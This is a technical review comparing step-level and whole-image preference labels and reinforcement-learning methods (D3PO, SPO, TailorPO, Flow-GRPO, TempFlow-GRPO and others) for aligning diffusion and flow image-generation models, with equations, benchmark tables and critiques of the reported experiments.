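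Subtracting the average score $b$ matters even more. It doesn't bias the gradient, because $b$ doesn't depend on the draw, but leaving it out adds $b^2$ to the variance. If aesthetic scores average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance becomes about 130 times as large.

### How this differs from a loss on pairs

D3PO's first update acts like a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. After that, its separate log-sigmoids weight the steps differently and set a target for each $\Delta_t$. A policy gradient sets no such targets and weights every step in a chain by the same factor. On fresh samples, its average update direction stays correct throughout training.

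A numerical reward also records how much better one image is than another. In the earlier example with independent layouts and textures, a pairwise loss on the texture step gave a difference of 0.71 between clean and messy textures, because layout decided many of the comparisons. The true difference is 1, which is exactly the difference between the average rewards of images with clean and messy textures.

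Old samples cause trouble for both approaches, but DDPO has a partial remedy. Take the example in which a clean texture follows only 20% of elaborate layouts. An elaborate layout scores 3 with a clean texture and 2 with a messy one, and the average over all images is 1.5. If a second model that produces both textures equally often trains on these samples, its net push towards the clean texture is

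$$0.2\times1.5\times0.5-0.8\times0.5\times0.5=-0.05$$

which has the wrong sign. One version of DDPO multiplies each step's gradient by the ratio of its probabilities under the current model and the model that generated it. Here the ratios are $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for clean and $0.5/0.8=0.625$ for messy, and the net push becomes $0.375-0.125=+0.25$.

This works only while the two models are similar. Black and colleagues clip the ratio, so that a step stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction the reward favours. With usual settings, a ratio of 2.5 would exceed the limit, and the clean texture would contribute nothing. Clipping allows several updates on one batch of fresh images, but it can't make a collection of images from various other models safe to use.

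### Making a flow model random

In the CVPR version of their paper, Liang and colleagues say that SPO can't be applied to Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux. These are flow models, which normally generate images deterministically, so SPO's four candidates would be identical, and a policy gradient would also lack the random steps it needs.

The obstacle is the sampler, though, and the sampler can change without retraining the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace it with a random one. With time running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), a rectified flow model predicts the direction $v_\theta$ from the image to the noise, and the usual sampler moves a small distance $\delta$ the other way. The random version adds two terms:

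$$x_{t-\delta}=x_t-\delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t)-\frac{\delta\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_T+\sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\;z,\qquad \hat x_T=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Here $\hat x_T$ is the model's estimate of the starting noise and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The sampler removes a little more of the old noise than usual and replaces it with new noise. For very small steps the two terms balance, so latents at every noise level keep the same distribution. But each latent now has many possible continuations, and each step is a Gaussian draw with a known probability. This makes it possible to branch from a shared latent in flow models too.

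The strength of the randomness is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is an adjustable constant. At $t=0.5$ with $a=0.7$ and ten equal steps, the sampler removes an additional 4.9% of the estimated noise and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. The removal and addition don't balance exactly at this step size, so even with a perfect estimate, the noise left after the step would have a standard deviation of 0.415 instead of 0.4. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that the noisier samples from Flow-GRPO's sampler degrade the reward signal, because reward models were trained on clean images.

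Liu and colleagues tested several values of the noise level $a$ while training a model to write legible text in its images. At $a=0.1$, progress was slow because the images differed too little. Progress became faster as $a$ rose to 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much stronger noise ruined the images, so they all got a reward of zero and training failed.

### One advantage for the whole chain

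Flow-GRPO trains this random sampler with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method developed for language models. For each prompt, it generates a group of $G$ images and measures how far each one's reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A^i=\frac{r(x_0^i,c)-\text{mean}\big(r(x_0^1,c),\dots,r(x_0^G,c)\big)}{\text{std}\big(r(x_0^1,c),\dots,r(x_0^G,c)\big)}$$

This is called the image's advantage. If four images have PickScores of 20, 21, 22 and 23, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The group average serves as $b$, so the method doesn't need a second network to predict the expected score. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's implementation differs from the formula by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's.

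The advantage has no time index, and *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that it therefore keeps the same value at every step. Each step of the fourth image gets an advantage of 1.34, including any that made the image worse. The training objective multiplies this number by the clipped probability ratio for each step and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

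The results strongly support the uniform reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with it raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 they used for the final tests, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. They attribute the speedup to sampling that takes less computation. Shorter chains also spread the reward over fewer steps, which should make it less noisy, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

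### One random step at a time

If only one step in a chain is random, differences in the final reward can only come from that step. He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, build their method on this idea:

1. Draw the starting noise and run the deterministic sampler as far as $x_k$.
2. Make several random draws of $x_{k-1}$ from that latent.
3. Finish each one deterministically and score the images.
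4. Use these scores to train step $k$, and repeat for the other steps.

All the branches share their earlier steps, so none starts from a better latent than the others, and the later steps add no randomness. Branching therefore removes both sources of error in the whole-image label, using an ordinary reward model that doesn't have to score noisy latents.

He and colleagues also directly measured how much each step affects the reward. For 200 prompts, with 24 images each, they made a single step random and recorded the standard deviation of the PickScore. It was highest in the first three steps and close to zero in the seventh to ninth. With this sampler, the steps therefore contribute less evenly than the equal-contribution model assumes. If an early step accounts for a third of the variance in the final score, a whole-image label is right about that step 70% of the time. For a late step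 that accounts for 1% of the variance, the label is right 53% of the time.

However, the standard deviation closely followed the amount of noise the sampler added at each step, so part of the pattern depends on the choice of $\sigma_t$.

He and colleagues also claim that any improvement that depends on the model's parameters comes entirely from the branching point. This isn't quite right, because the deterministic steps use the same network and change when it does. But each step serves as the branching point in turn, so if the noise is small and the rewards aren't rescaled, the updates for all steps add up to a multiple of the gradient of the deterministic sampler's reward. People normally use this sampler to generate images.

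Rescaling by the standard deviation makes a tiny difference between two late branches count as much as a large difference between two early ones. He et al. calculate that a step's influence on the update is then proportional to $\sqrt{\delta(1-t)/t}$. With equal steps, this factor is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, so training concentrates on the late steps, which matter least to the picture. They correct this by multiplying each step's loss by the amount of noise the step adds, $\sigma_t\sqrt\delta$, which gives steps of equal length equal influence.

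The main experiments used four starting noises per prompt and six branches from each noise, to match Flow-GRPO's groups of 24 images. The method calculates advantages separately for each starting noise, because otherwise a poor draw from promising noise could get a higher advantage than a good draw from unpromising noise.

After 3,800 training steps, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.97 on GenEval with TempFlow-GRPO, compared with 0.88 with Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600 steps to reach 0.95, and TempFlow-GRPO about 2,000. But these steps are parameter updates, and branching needs more computation per update. In a ten-step chain, six branches at every step take 280 passes through the network for each starting noise, while six ordinary chains take 60. In their PickScore comparison, He and colleagues also report an advantage per GPU-hour.

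Better credit assignment explains only part of the gain. The most effective change was weighting each step by its noise, which doesn't require knowing which draws were good. After 1,200 training steps, it raised Flow-GRPO's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.92. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about five percentage points to branching and two to using separate groups for each starting noise. In Diffusion-DPO, sampling early steps more often hadn't helped. But Flow-GRPO trains on the model's own chains, and its rescaled advantages had already given the late steps too much influence.

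B2-DiffuRL, the method of *Towards Better Alignment* (2025), branches less often. It splits the chain once, at the start of a training interval that runs to the end of the chain, and contrasts branches with positive and negative rewards. This removes the influence of everything before the interval, but all steps inside the interval still share one reward. If the interval has five equal steps, the sign of the reward difference is right for each step 65% of the time, compared with 57% for a chain of 20 steps. *BranchGRPO* (2025) extends branching to a tree and prunes some branches. Its discussion leaves open how best to weight the rewards it combines.

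### Rewarding each step's gain

Instead of making most steps deterministic, a method can keep the random chain and estimate the reward before and after each step. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, finish an image deterministically from every latent in the chain and score it. If $R_t$ is the score of the image finished from $x_t$, the reward for the step is

$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t$$

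Suppose the images finished from four successive latents score 5.0, 5.4, 5.2 and 5.9, the last being the actual result. Rewarding each step by the change in score gives the three steps 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7, which add up to the final score minus the first estimate. Flow-GRPO would give all three the same advantage, based on the final 5.9.

Such estimates show that the score doesn't rise steadily along the chain. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) also finishes images deterministically from intermediate latents, and finds that the reward can oscillate frequently during denoising. So even a chain that ends in a good image can contain steps that lowered the estimated reward. This is evidence that uniform credit gives some steps the wrong credit, but it doesn't show what proportion.

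However, the deterministic score isn't the expected score under the random sampler. If it were, the gains at each step would average zero, but with $a=0.7$, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all gains at late steps were negative. The random sampler adds more noise at these steps than the few remaining steps can remove, so a random step usually leads to a worse image than a deterministic one. A penalty shared by all images in a group does no harm, because subtracting the group average removes it. But when every available draw makes the image worse, training can only reinforce the least bad one. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately at each step until gains and losses are better balanced.

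*Alleviating Sparse Rewards* objects that a step's immediate gain leaves out its effect on how the reward develops later. This is true when the values are deterministic estimates. A latent may lead to a good image if the remaining steps are deterministic but be easily spoiled by noise, and the immediate gain of the step that produced it won't reflect this. The objection would not apply to exact values, because $V(x_{t-1})$ is then an average over everything that can happen afterwards.

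To include the later effects, a method can credit step $t$ with its own gain and all later ones, which add up to $r(x_0,c)-R_t$. The policy gradient is then correct on average even if $R_t$ is a poor estimate, because $R_t$ doesn't depend on the random draw at that step. But the randomness of the later steps adds noise again. In the simple model with 20 equal steps and exact values, the variance of the estimate would again be $21a^2$ at the first step and would fall to $2a^2$ only at the last. Crediting only the immediate gain keeps the variance at $2a^2$ at every step, but the update is then accurate only if the estimates are.

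Finishing an image from every latent also takes a lot of computation. A ten-step chain can require as many as 55 passes beyond the original ten, although the method can use fewer steps to finish each image.

Dividing the reward among steps is easier when the chain is short. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) presents Stepwise Diffusion Policy Optimization for models that need only a few steps. The method bases each step's reward on the clean image predicted at that step, without finishing the chain. To save further computation, it scores only some of these images and estimates the other rewards from the similarity between latents. It then trains on differences between the rewards. With four equal steps, a whole-image label would already be right 67% of the time, which leaves less for step rewards to correct.

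### Different rewards for different stages

A more radical proposal is to withhold the final reward from some steps altogether. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, divide the chain into three stages. The first ends when the ratio of signal to noise settles into a steady trend. The second ends when the same happens to the change in CLIP score (the match between the predicted clean image and the prompt) from one step to the next. Their method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), has a different reward for each stage:

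| Stage | Reward for a step |
|---|---|
| Early | $\lambda_t\lVert x_t-x_T\rVert^2$ |
| Middle | $r(x_0,c)+\Delta\mathcal E_t\,\lVert\hat x_0(x_t)-\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\rVert^2$ |
| Late | $-\tfrac12\lVert\hat x_0(x_t)-x_0^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2$ |

The early reward favors movement of the latent away from the starting noise, with a weight $\lambda_t$ that grows as the noise decreases. In the middle stage, steps get the final reward plus a bonus for changing the predicted image. The bonus includes the factor $\Delta\mathcal E_t$, the change in CLIP score, so a change that lowers the score brings a penalty. The late reward favors predictions close to $x_0^{\text{pre}}$, the original model's image for the same prompt.

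Only the steps in the middle stage receive the final reward, and each receives all of it, so the method doesn't divide the reward among steps. The early reward doesn't measure preference, since a latent can move far from its starting noise towards a bad picture as easily as towards a good one.

Yan and colleagues justify the early stage by arguing that the final image is still so uncertain that a step's effect on the reward is weak. They prove that this uncertainty falls steadily during denoising, but they assume that image features are Gaussian and all have the same variance. A step should get credit for the uncertainty it removes, and that amount depends heavily on the feature. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, their formula implies that the noisiest quarter of the timesteps removes only 5% of the uncertainty about a feature with a variance of 1, but 79% for a feature with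 a variance of 100. Broad features such as layout vary much more than fine texture, so the early steps can determine much of the picture.

The measurements by He and colleagues support this, since PickScore varied most with the random draws in the first three steps. TempFlow-GRPO therefore gives the early steps more weight, while SGPO gives them no preference reward. The two papers mostly use different models and samplers, and neither tests the other's method.

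Yan and colleagues also attribute reward hacking, in which the score rises while the pictures get worse in other ways, to copying one reward to every step. The mathematics of the policy gradient doesn't support this. The gradient has the same average direction whether it uses the final reward or the exact contribution of each step, so training with perfect credit assignment would exploit a flawed reward model too, and probably faster. Liu and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which is to penalize the model for leaving the reference model. Without the penalty, training on GenEval lowered DeQA, a measure of image quality, from 4.07 to 2.77. With it, DeQA was 4.01 and the GenEval score still reached 0.95. In both runs, every step received the same reward.

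SGPO's results are nevertheless good. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6, and then compared other measures (HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100):

| Method | LAION aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.92 | 28.0 | – |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.90 | 26.6 | 95.2 |
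| D3PO | 5.97 | 21.10 | 0.83 | 27.6 | 72.4 |
| B2-DiffuRL | 6.03 | 21.09 | 0.97 | 27.9 | 53.3 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 1.00 | 27.8 | 49.4 |

In this comparison, SGPO is DDPO with the three stage rewards added. At the same aesthetic score, it did better than plain DDPO on all the other measures, as did B2-DiffuRL, which keeps the final reward but branches. The distance in the last column is a less independent test of SGPO. Yan and colleagues seem to have measured it from the original model's own images, since they give no value for that model, and SGPO's late reward directly favours staying close to those images.

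The paper's tests of the separate parts suggest that the stages aren't the main reason for faster training. With PickScore as the target, the baseline took 10.4 hours to reach a score of 22.2, and the full method took 6.6. A version with the same exploration bonus at every stage took 8.0 hours, so nearly two thirds of the time saved was possible without dividing the chain into stages.

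## Do models trained with step-level labels produce better images?

Models trained with step-level labels produce images that score better on most automatic measures and that people find somewhat more attractive. They are not reliably better at following the prompt, since Diffusion-DPO, which uses whole-image labels, does this better than SPO. It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the labels, because SPO and TailorPO differ in several other ways from the methods they are compared with.

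### What whole-image labels achieve

In the tests where a computed score replaced the human judge, D3PO nearly matched three methods that Yang and colleagues trained directly on the scores. These were DDPO, DPOK (DDPO with a penalty for diverging from the original model) and Reward Weighted, which weights each image's training loss by its score.

They also trained D3PO on human judgments of how well images match their prompts. Five people who had not labelled the training images then judged pictures from four models for 300 prompts:

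| Training | Share of human votes | CLIP Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 30.7 | 0.04 |
| Imitating the preferred images | 11% | 31.0 | 0.08 |
| Reward Weighted | 18.7% | 31.5 | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 31.9 | 0.27 |

With 300 prompts, the standard error of D3PO's share is at most about three percentage points, so chance can't explain its lead. The model trained to imitate the preferred images won fewer votes than the original model, which suggests that D3PO benefits from also making the dispreferred images less likely. But none of the four models was trained with step-level labels, so the test shows only that whole-image labels can work well.

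D3PO also works where no reward model exists. In one experiment, people sorted 1,000 images for the prompt "1 hand" in each of five epochs, and the share of normal hands rose. In another, they marked deformed anime characters, and D3PO treated every unmarked image as better than the marked ones. In a third, one person labelled 1,000 images per epoch and a second checked the labels, and the share of unsafe images fell. Yang and colleagues did not compare D3PO with other methods on these tasks. SPO and TailorPO would have needed an automatic judge of deformity or safety that also works on unfinished images.

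### SPO improves looks more than faithfulness

Liang and colleagues trained D3PO, DDPO and SPO on the same 4,000 prompts. D3PO and DDPO used PickScore to judge finished images, while SPO used its own judge. For Diffusion-DPO, they took a published model. They tested all of them on 500 other prompts from Pick-a-Pic (HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100 in this section):

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
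|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.163 | 5.365 |
| D3PO | 20.76 | 23.97 | −0.124 | 5.527 |
| DDPO | 21.06 | 24.91 | 0.082 | 5.591 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.98 | 25.05 | 0.112 | 5.505 |
| SPO | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.171 | 5.887 |

SPO has the best score in every column. D3PO achieved only 7% to 31% of SPO's gain over the original model, depending on the judge, while DDPO achieved 42% to 73%. DDPO also credits every step with the score of the finished image, so whole-image credit can't be the only reason D3PO gained so little here.

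On SDXL, SPO again scored highest on all four measures. Its aesthetic score was 6.36, compared with 5.95 for the original model, 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO and 6.10 for MaPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. On the other three measures, Diffusion-DPO's gain was between half and three quarters of SPO's. The SDXL test did not include D3PO or DDPO.

Ten people then compared SDXL images for 300 prompts. SPO's images won 52.8% of the comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on general preference and 58.3% on visual appeal. The two methods were about level on agreement with the prompt. If the raters had to choose a winner, 52.8% is too close to an even split to be convincing, because the standard error can be as large as three percentage points. The lead in visual appeal is harder to attribute to chance.

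GenEval gives a clearer picture of how well the models follow prompts. Liang and colleagues ran it on SDXL. A different team ran it on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced LPO:

| GenEval score | SDXL, SPO paper | SDXL, LPO paper | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
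| Original model | 53.43 | 49.40 | 42.56 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 59.58 | 57.78 | 43.79 |
| SPO | 55.20 | 50.52 | 40.46 |
| LPO | – | 59.27 | 48.39 |

Diffusion-DPO beat SPO in all three tests, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO scored below the original model. In the first test, the largest difference was in matching attributes to objects, such as giving each of two things the right colour. Diffusion-DPO raised that score from 17.75 to 29.50, and SPO raised it to 20.00. Liang and colleagues accept that SPO is weaker here and explain that its design doesn't fully capture changes in layout.

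Results were similar on a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, which has eight categories, including shape, texture and spatial relations. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO scored higher than SPO in every category. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO improved on the original model in all eight categories, while SPO scored below the original in five.

However, step-level labels don't always make a model worse at following prompts. LPO also compares candidates from a shared latent, and it beat Diffusion-DPO on GenEval with both models. Unlike SPO, it trains on the noisiest steps, and its judge gives extra weight to the prompt.

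The LPO paper also reports automatic-judge scores for the published SPO and Diffusion-DPO models. SPO kept its lead on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO still had the higher aesthetic score (5.93 against 5.60) and the higher PickScore, but Diffusion-DPO led on ImageReward (0.30 against 0.17) and HPSv2. SPO led on the newer HPSv2.1. Liang and colleagues probably used that version too, because the HPSv2 scores they report are close to the HPSv2.1 scores in the LPO paper. The independent test therefore confirms SPO's aesthetic advantage, but its advantage in overall preference depends on the judge.

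### Why D3PO beats SPO in the TailorPO tests

Ren and colleagues tested the methods on 45 simple prompts about animals and found a different order:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | Compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.20 | 27.51 | 0.65 | 5.79 | −105.51 |
| DDPO | 20.24 | 28.00 | 0.99 | 6.57 | −37.37 |
| D3PO | 20.40 | 27.80 | 0.95 | 6.46 | −29.31 |
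| SPO | 20.38 | 27.88 | 0.95 | 5.89 | – |
| TailorPO | 20.34 | 28.37 | 1.20 | 6.66 | −6.71 |
| TailorPO-G | 20.68 | 28.03 | 1.26 | 6.96 | – |

In this test, D3PO has a much higher aesthetic score than SPO. SPO scored 5.89 both here and in the earlier table, but the original model scored 5.79 here and 5.37 in the earlier table because the prompts were different. SPO therefore gained only 0.10 in this test, compared with 0.52 in the earlier one.

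The training target probably explains the reversal. For each column, Ren and colleagues trained D3PO, DDPO and TailorPO on the score that the column reports. They write that all methods used these scores as reward models, but also that they ran SPO's released code with its original settings, which would mean using SPO's own judge. They report no compressibility result for SPO, which would make sense if they scored a single SPO model on the other four measures. In that case, the aesthetic column would compare a D3PO model trained to raise the aesthetic score with an SPO model trained on general preference. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, neither method trained on the aesthetic score.

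If this is right, SPO did well in the other columns. One SPO model matched three D3PO models on ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, even though each D3PO model had been trained on the score used to compare it.

The comparison between D3PO and TailorPO is fairer because both trained on the same scores. TailorPO scored higher on four of the five metrics, and D3PO scored higher on PickScore. D3PO achieved 77% of TailorPO's gain in the aesthetic score, 55% in ImageReward and 34% in HPSv2. Whole-image labels look much more effective here than in the SPO paper.

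The difference was smaller on unfamiliar prompts. Ren and colleagues took the models trained on animals and tested them on 500 complex prompts. The aesthetic score was 6.26 for TailorPO, 6.14 for D3PO and 5.69 for the original model. On ImageReward, TailorPO and D3PO both scored 0.11, while SPO scored 0.15.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues trained TailorPO on the 4,000 prompts from the SPO paper and reported an aesthetic score of 6.05, compared with 5.89 for SPO. But they copied SPO's score from the SPO paper, and the two teams' measurements don't match. On what appear to be the same 500 test prompts, Liang and colleagues measured 5.37 for the original model and Ren and colleagues measured 5.69. Relative to these baselines, SPO gained 0.52 and TailorPO gained 0.36, even though TailorPO had trained on the aesthetic score. TailorPO's gain on ImageReward is still larger than SPO's,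 at 0.42 against 0.33, but ImageReward was again its training target.

In the user study by Ren and colleagues, ten people judged 225 pairs of images for each pair of methods, without knowing which method had made which image. They could call a draw if two images looked very similar or were both unappealing. TailorPO and TailorPO-G had a clear advantage over the other methods. But all the images were of animals and came from prompts used in training, so the study doesn't show whether people would see the same advantage with other subjects or new prompts.

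### Testing labels and shared latents separately

SPO and TailorPO both change two things about D3PO: what the judge sees, and whether the compared steps start from the same latent. Separating the effects requires all four combinations. The table shows the aesthetic scores that Ren and colleagues report on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and how often the label would be right, averaged over all steps, in the simple model with 20 equal steps and a perfect judge:

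| What the judge sees | Compared steps | Labels right in the simple model | Aesthetic score, TailorPO tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 5.79 |
| Finished images | Separate chains | 57% | 6.46 |
| Finished images | Shared latent | 63% | – |
| Unfinished images | Separate chains | 63% | 6.40 |
| Unfinished images | Shared latent | 100% | 6.69 |

In these tests, judging unfinished images raised the aesthetic score above D3PO's only when the compared steps also shared a latent. The simple model predicts a similar result.

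Neither Ren and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report a test of whole-image labels with a shared latent, which would help explain the gain. If this combination also scored around 6.4 in the TailorPO tests, the gain would come from combining accurate labels with a shared latent. If it scored close to 6.7, the shared latent alone would account for most of the gain, and judging unfinished images would be unnecessary.

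The last row probably includes a third change, besides the difference in random seeds mentioned earlier. TailorPO continues the chain from the better candidate, so adding the shared latent also changes which latents the model trains on.

A proper experiment would use the same reward model, prompts, denoising steps, $\beta$ and number of updates for all four combinations. In the two versions with a shared latent, the chain should continue from a random candidate. Each combination would need several seeds, since SPO's two equivalent runs differed by 0.08 in aesthetic score.

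The missing version would not take very much compute. Suppose it trains at TailorPO's five steps. At each step, the sampler draws two candidates and continues from one at random, so the main chain already produces that candidate's finished image. Only the other candidate needs its own continuation. The five continuations take 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3 passes through the network. With the main chain's 20 passes, the total is 75 per prompt, compared with 40 for a pair of D3PO chains.

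B2-DiffuRL, the method in *Towards Better Alignment*, comes closest to this version because it compares the finished images of branches from one latent. The paper reports that with this method, images from DDPO, DPO and DPOK match their prompts better and are more varied.

But B2-DiffuRL also changes the order of training, starting with only the last steps of the chain and gradually adding earlier ones until it trains on the whole chain. By then, the branches share only the starting noise, as D3PO's chains do, so they share an intermediate latent for only part of the training. B2-DiffuRL also trains on only the best and worst continuations, whereas DDPO trains on every image. TempFlow-GRPO also gained from scoring finished images generated from a shared latent, but it is a reinforcement-learning method for flow models.

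Few-step models may be an exception to the finding that step-level labels do little for separate chains. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* compares two independent chains for the same prompt and rewards each step for its predicted clean image. With SD-Turbo, a model made for very short chains, this method produced sharp images in a few steps, while DDPO's images were blurrier than the original model's. Such models predict the finished image well even from early latents, so a judge has more information when scoring early steps. But the method also gives more weight to producing good images in few steps and shuffles the order of the updates, so the better images may not be due to the step rewards.

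### Other differences between the methods

SPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO could come partly from using fresh images instead of a fixed collection. D3PO and DDPO also use fresh images, so they are better comparisons, but Liang and colleagues included them only in the test on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The judges in the tests are not independent of the training either. The judge used to train SPO is a modified PickScore, and both its training data and the test prompts came from Pick-a-Pic. A high PickScore is therefore weak evidence that SPO makes better images than Diffusion-DPO. It is stronger evidence that SPO makes better images than D3PO, which also trained on PickScore. The LAION aesthetic score is more independent because none of the methods in the SPO paper used it as a reward, and SPO has a large advantage on it in both the SPO and LPO papers.

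In the main TailorPO tests, by contrast, most methods were evaluated with the same score they were trained on. Ren and colleagues also evaluated each TailorPO-G model on the other scores. The model trained on the aesthetic score improved on all four. The model trained on HPSv2 improved on HPSv2 and ImageReward, but its aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.45 and its PickScore from 20.20 to 20.04.

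All three papers used older models. Besides Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, Ren and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TailorPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 7.60 and DDPO to 7.06. The LPO paper leaves flow models and larger transformer-based generators to future work. He and colleagues found that branching helped on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they compared two reinforcement-learning methods and did not test D3PO, SPO or TailorPO.

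Switching to a better model can improve images more than using better labels. Liang and colleagues found that the original SDXL scores higher on all four measures than Stable Diffusion 1.5 does after SPO training, including PickScore (21.95 compared with 21.43). A method that improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also help less with a newer model that already avoids many of the same faults.

### Does SPO need less training time?

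Liang and colleagues say that SPO, including training the judge, takes 20.8% of Diffusion-DPO's GPU time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% for SDXL. The LPO paper gives the same totals for SPO but only 240 and 2,560 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO, instead of 384 and 4,800. By the LPO paper's figures, SPO takes 33% and 9% of Diffusion-DPO's time, which is still a large saving.

Neither comparison shows that step-level labels make training faster. The methods use different data, as mentioned earlier, and SPO trains only LoRA's added parameters. The papers also compare the time taken by complete training runs, which end at different scores, instead of the time needed to reach the same score. The relevant comparison would be SPO against D3PO, with the same prompts and the same set of trained parameters, but Liang and colleagues give no training time for D3PO.

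The judge accounts for 40% of SPO's GPU time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and half of it with SDXL, so someone who already has a suitable judge would need only 48 or 118 GPU-hours, respectively. But the judge was trained on more than 580,000 human-labelled pairs, and the GPU time doesn't include collecting those labels. Diffusion-DPO also depends on such labels. D3PO can start without any, but then people have to judge new images throughout training.

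### Higher scores with worse pictures

Training on compressibility, a score that rewards small image files, can lead to reward hacking, also called reward over-optimisation. TailorPO reduced the average file size by 94%, compared with 72% for D3PO and 65% for DDPO. But Ren and colleagues show that all these methods can produce images with blank backgrounds when trained on this score. A blank background makes the file smaller, so TailorPO's larger reduction doesn't mean that its images are better.

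More accurate step labels don't reduce this risk, because they are accurate only with respect to the score. TailorPO-G increases it. In the earlier test, a stronger push raised the aesthetic score but sharply lowered ImageReward. Increasing the push from 0.1 to 0.2 as the image became clearer worked better, with an aesthetic score of 7.11 and an ImageReward score of 1.25.

SPO has a milder version of the problem. According to the LPO paper, SPO's emphasis on aesthetics can fill images with so much detail that they look cluttered. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't measure whether the extra detail distracts from what the user asked for.

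Over-optimisation can also make images less varied. *Towards Better Alignment* gives the example of the prompt "a bear washing dishes". Cartoons tend to match this prompt better than realistic images do, perhaps because the original training data mostly showed such scenes as cartoons. A model trained on whole-image rewards may therefore end up producing only cartoons. If the compared images come from a latent in which the style is already settled, they are all cartoons or all realistic, so the comparison can't reward one style over the other. This only partly prevents the problem, because early latents leave the style open, and training on those steps can still push the model towards cartoons.
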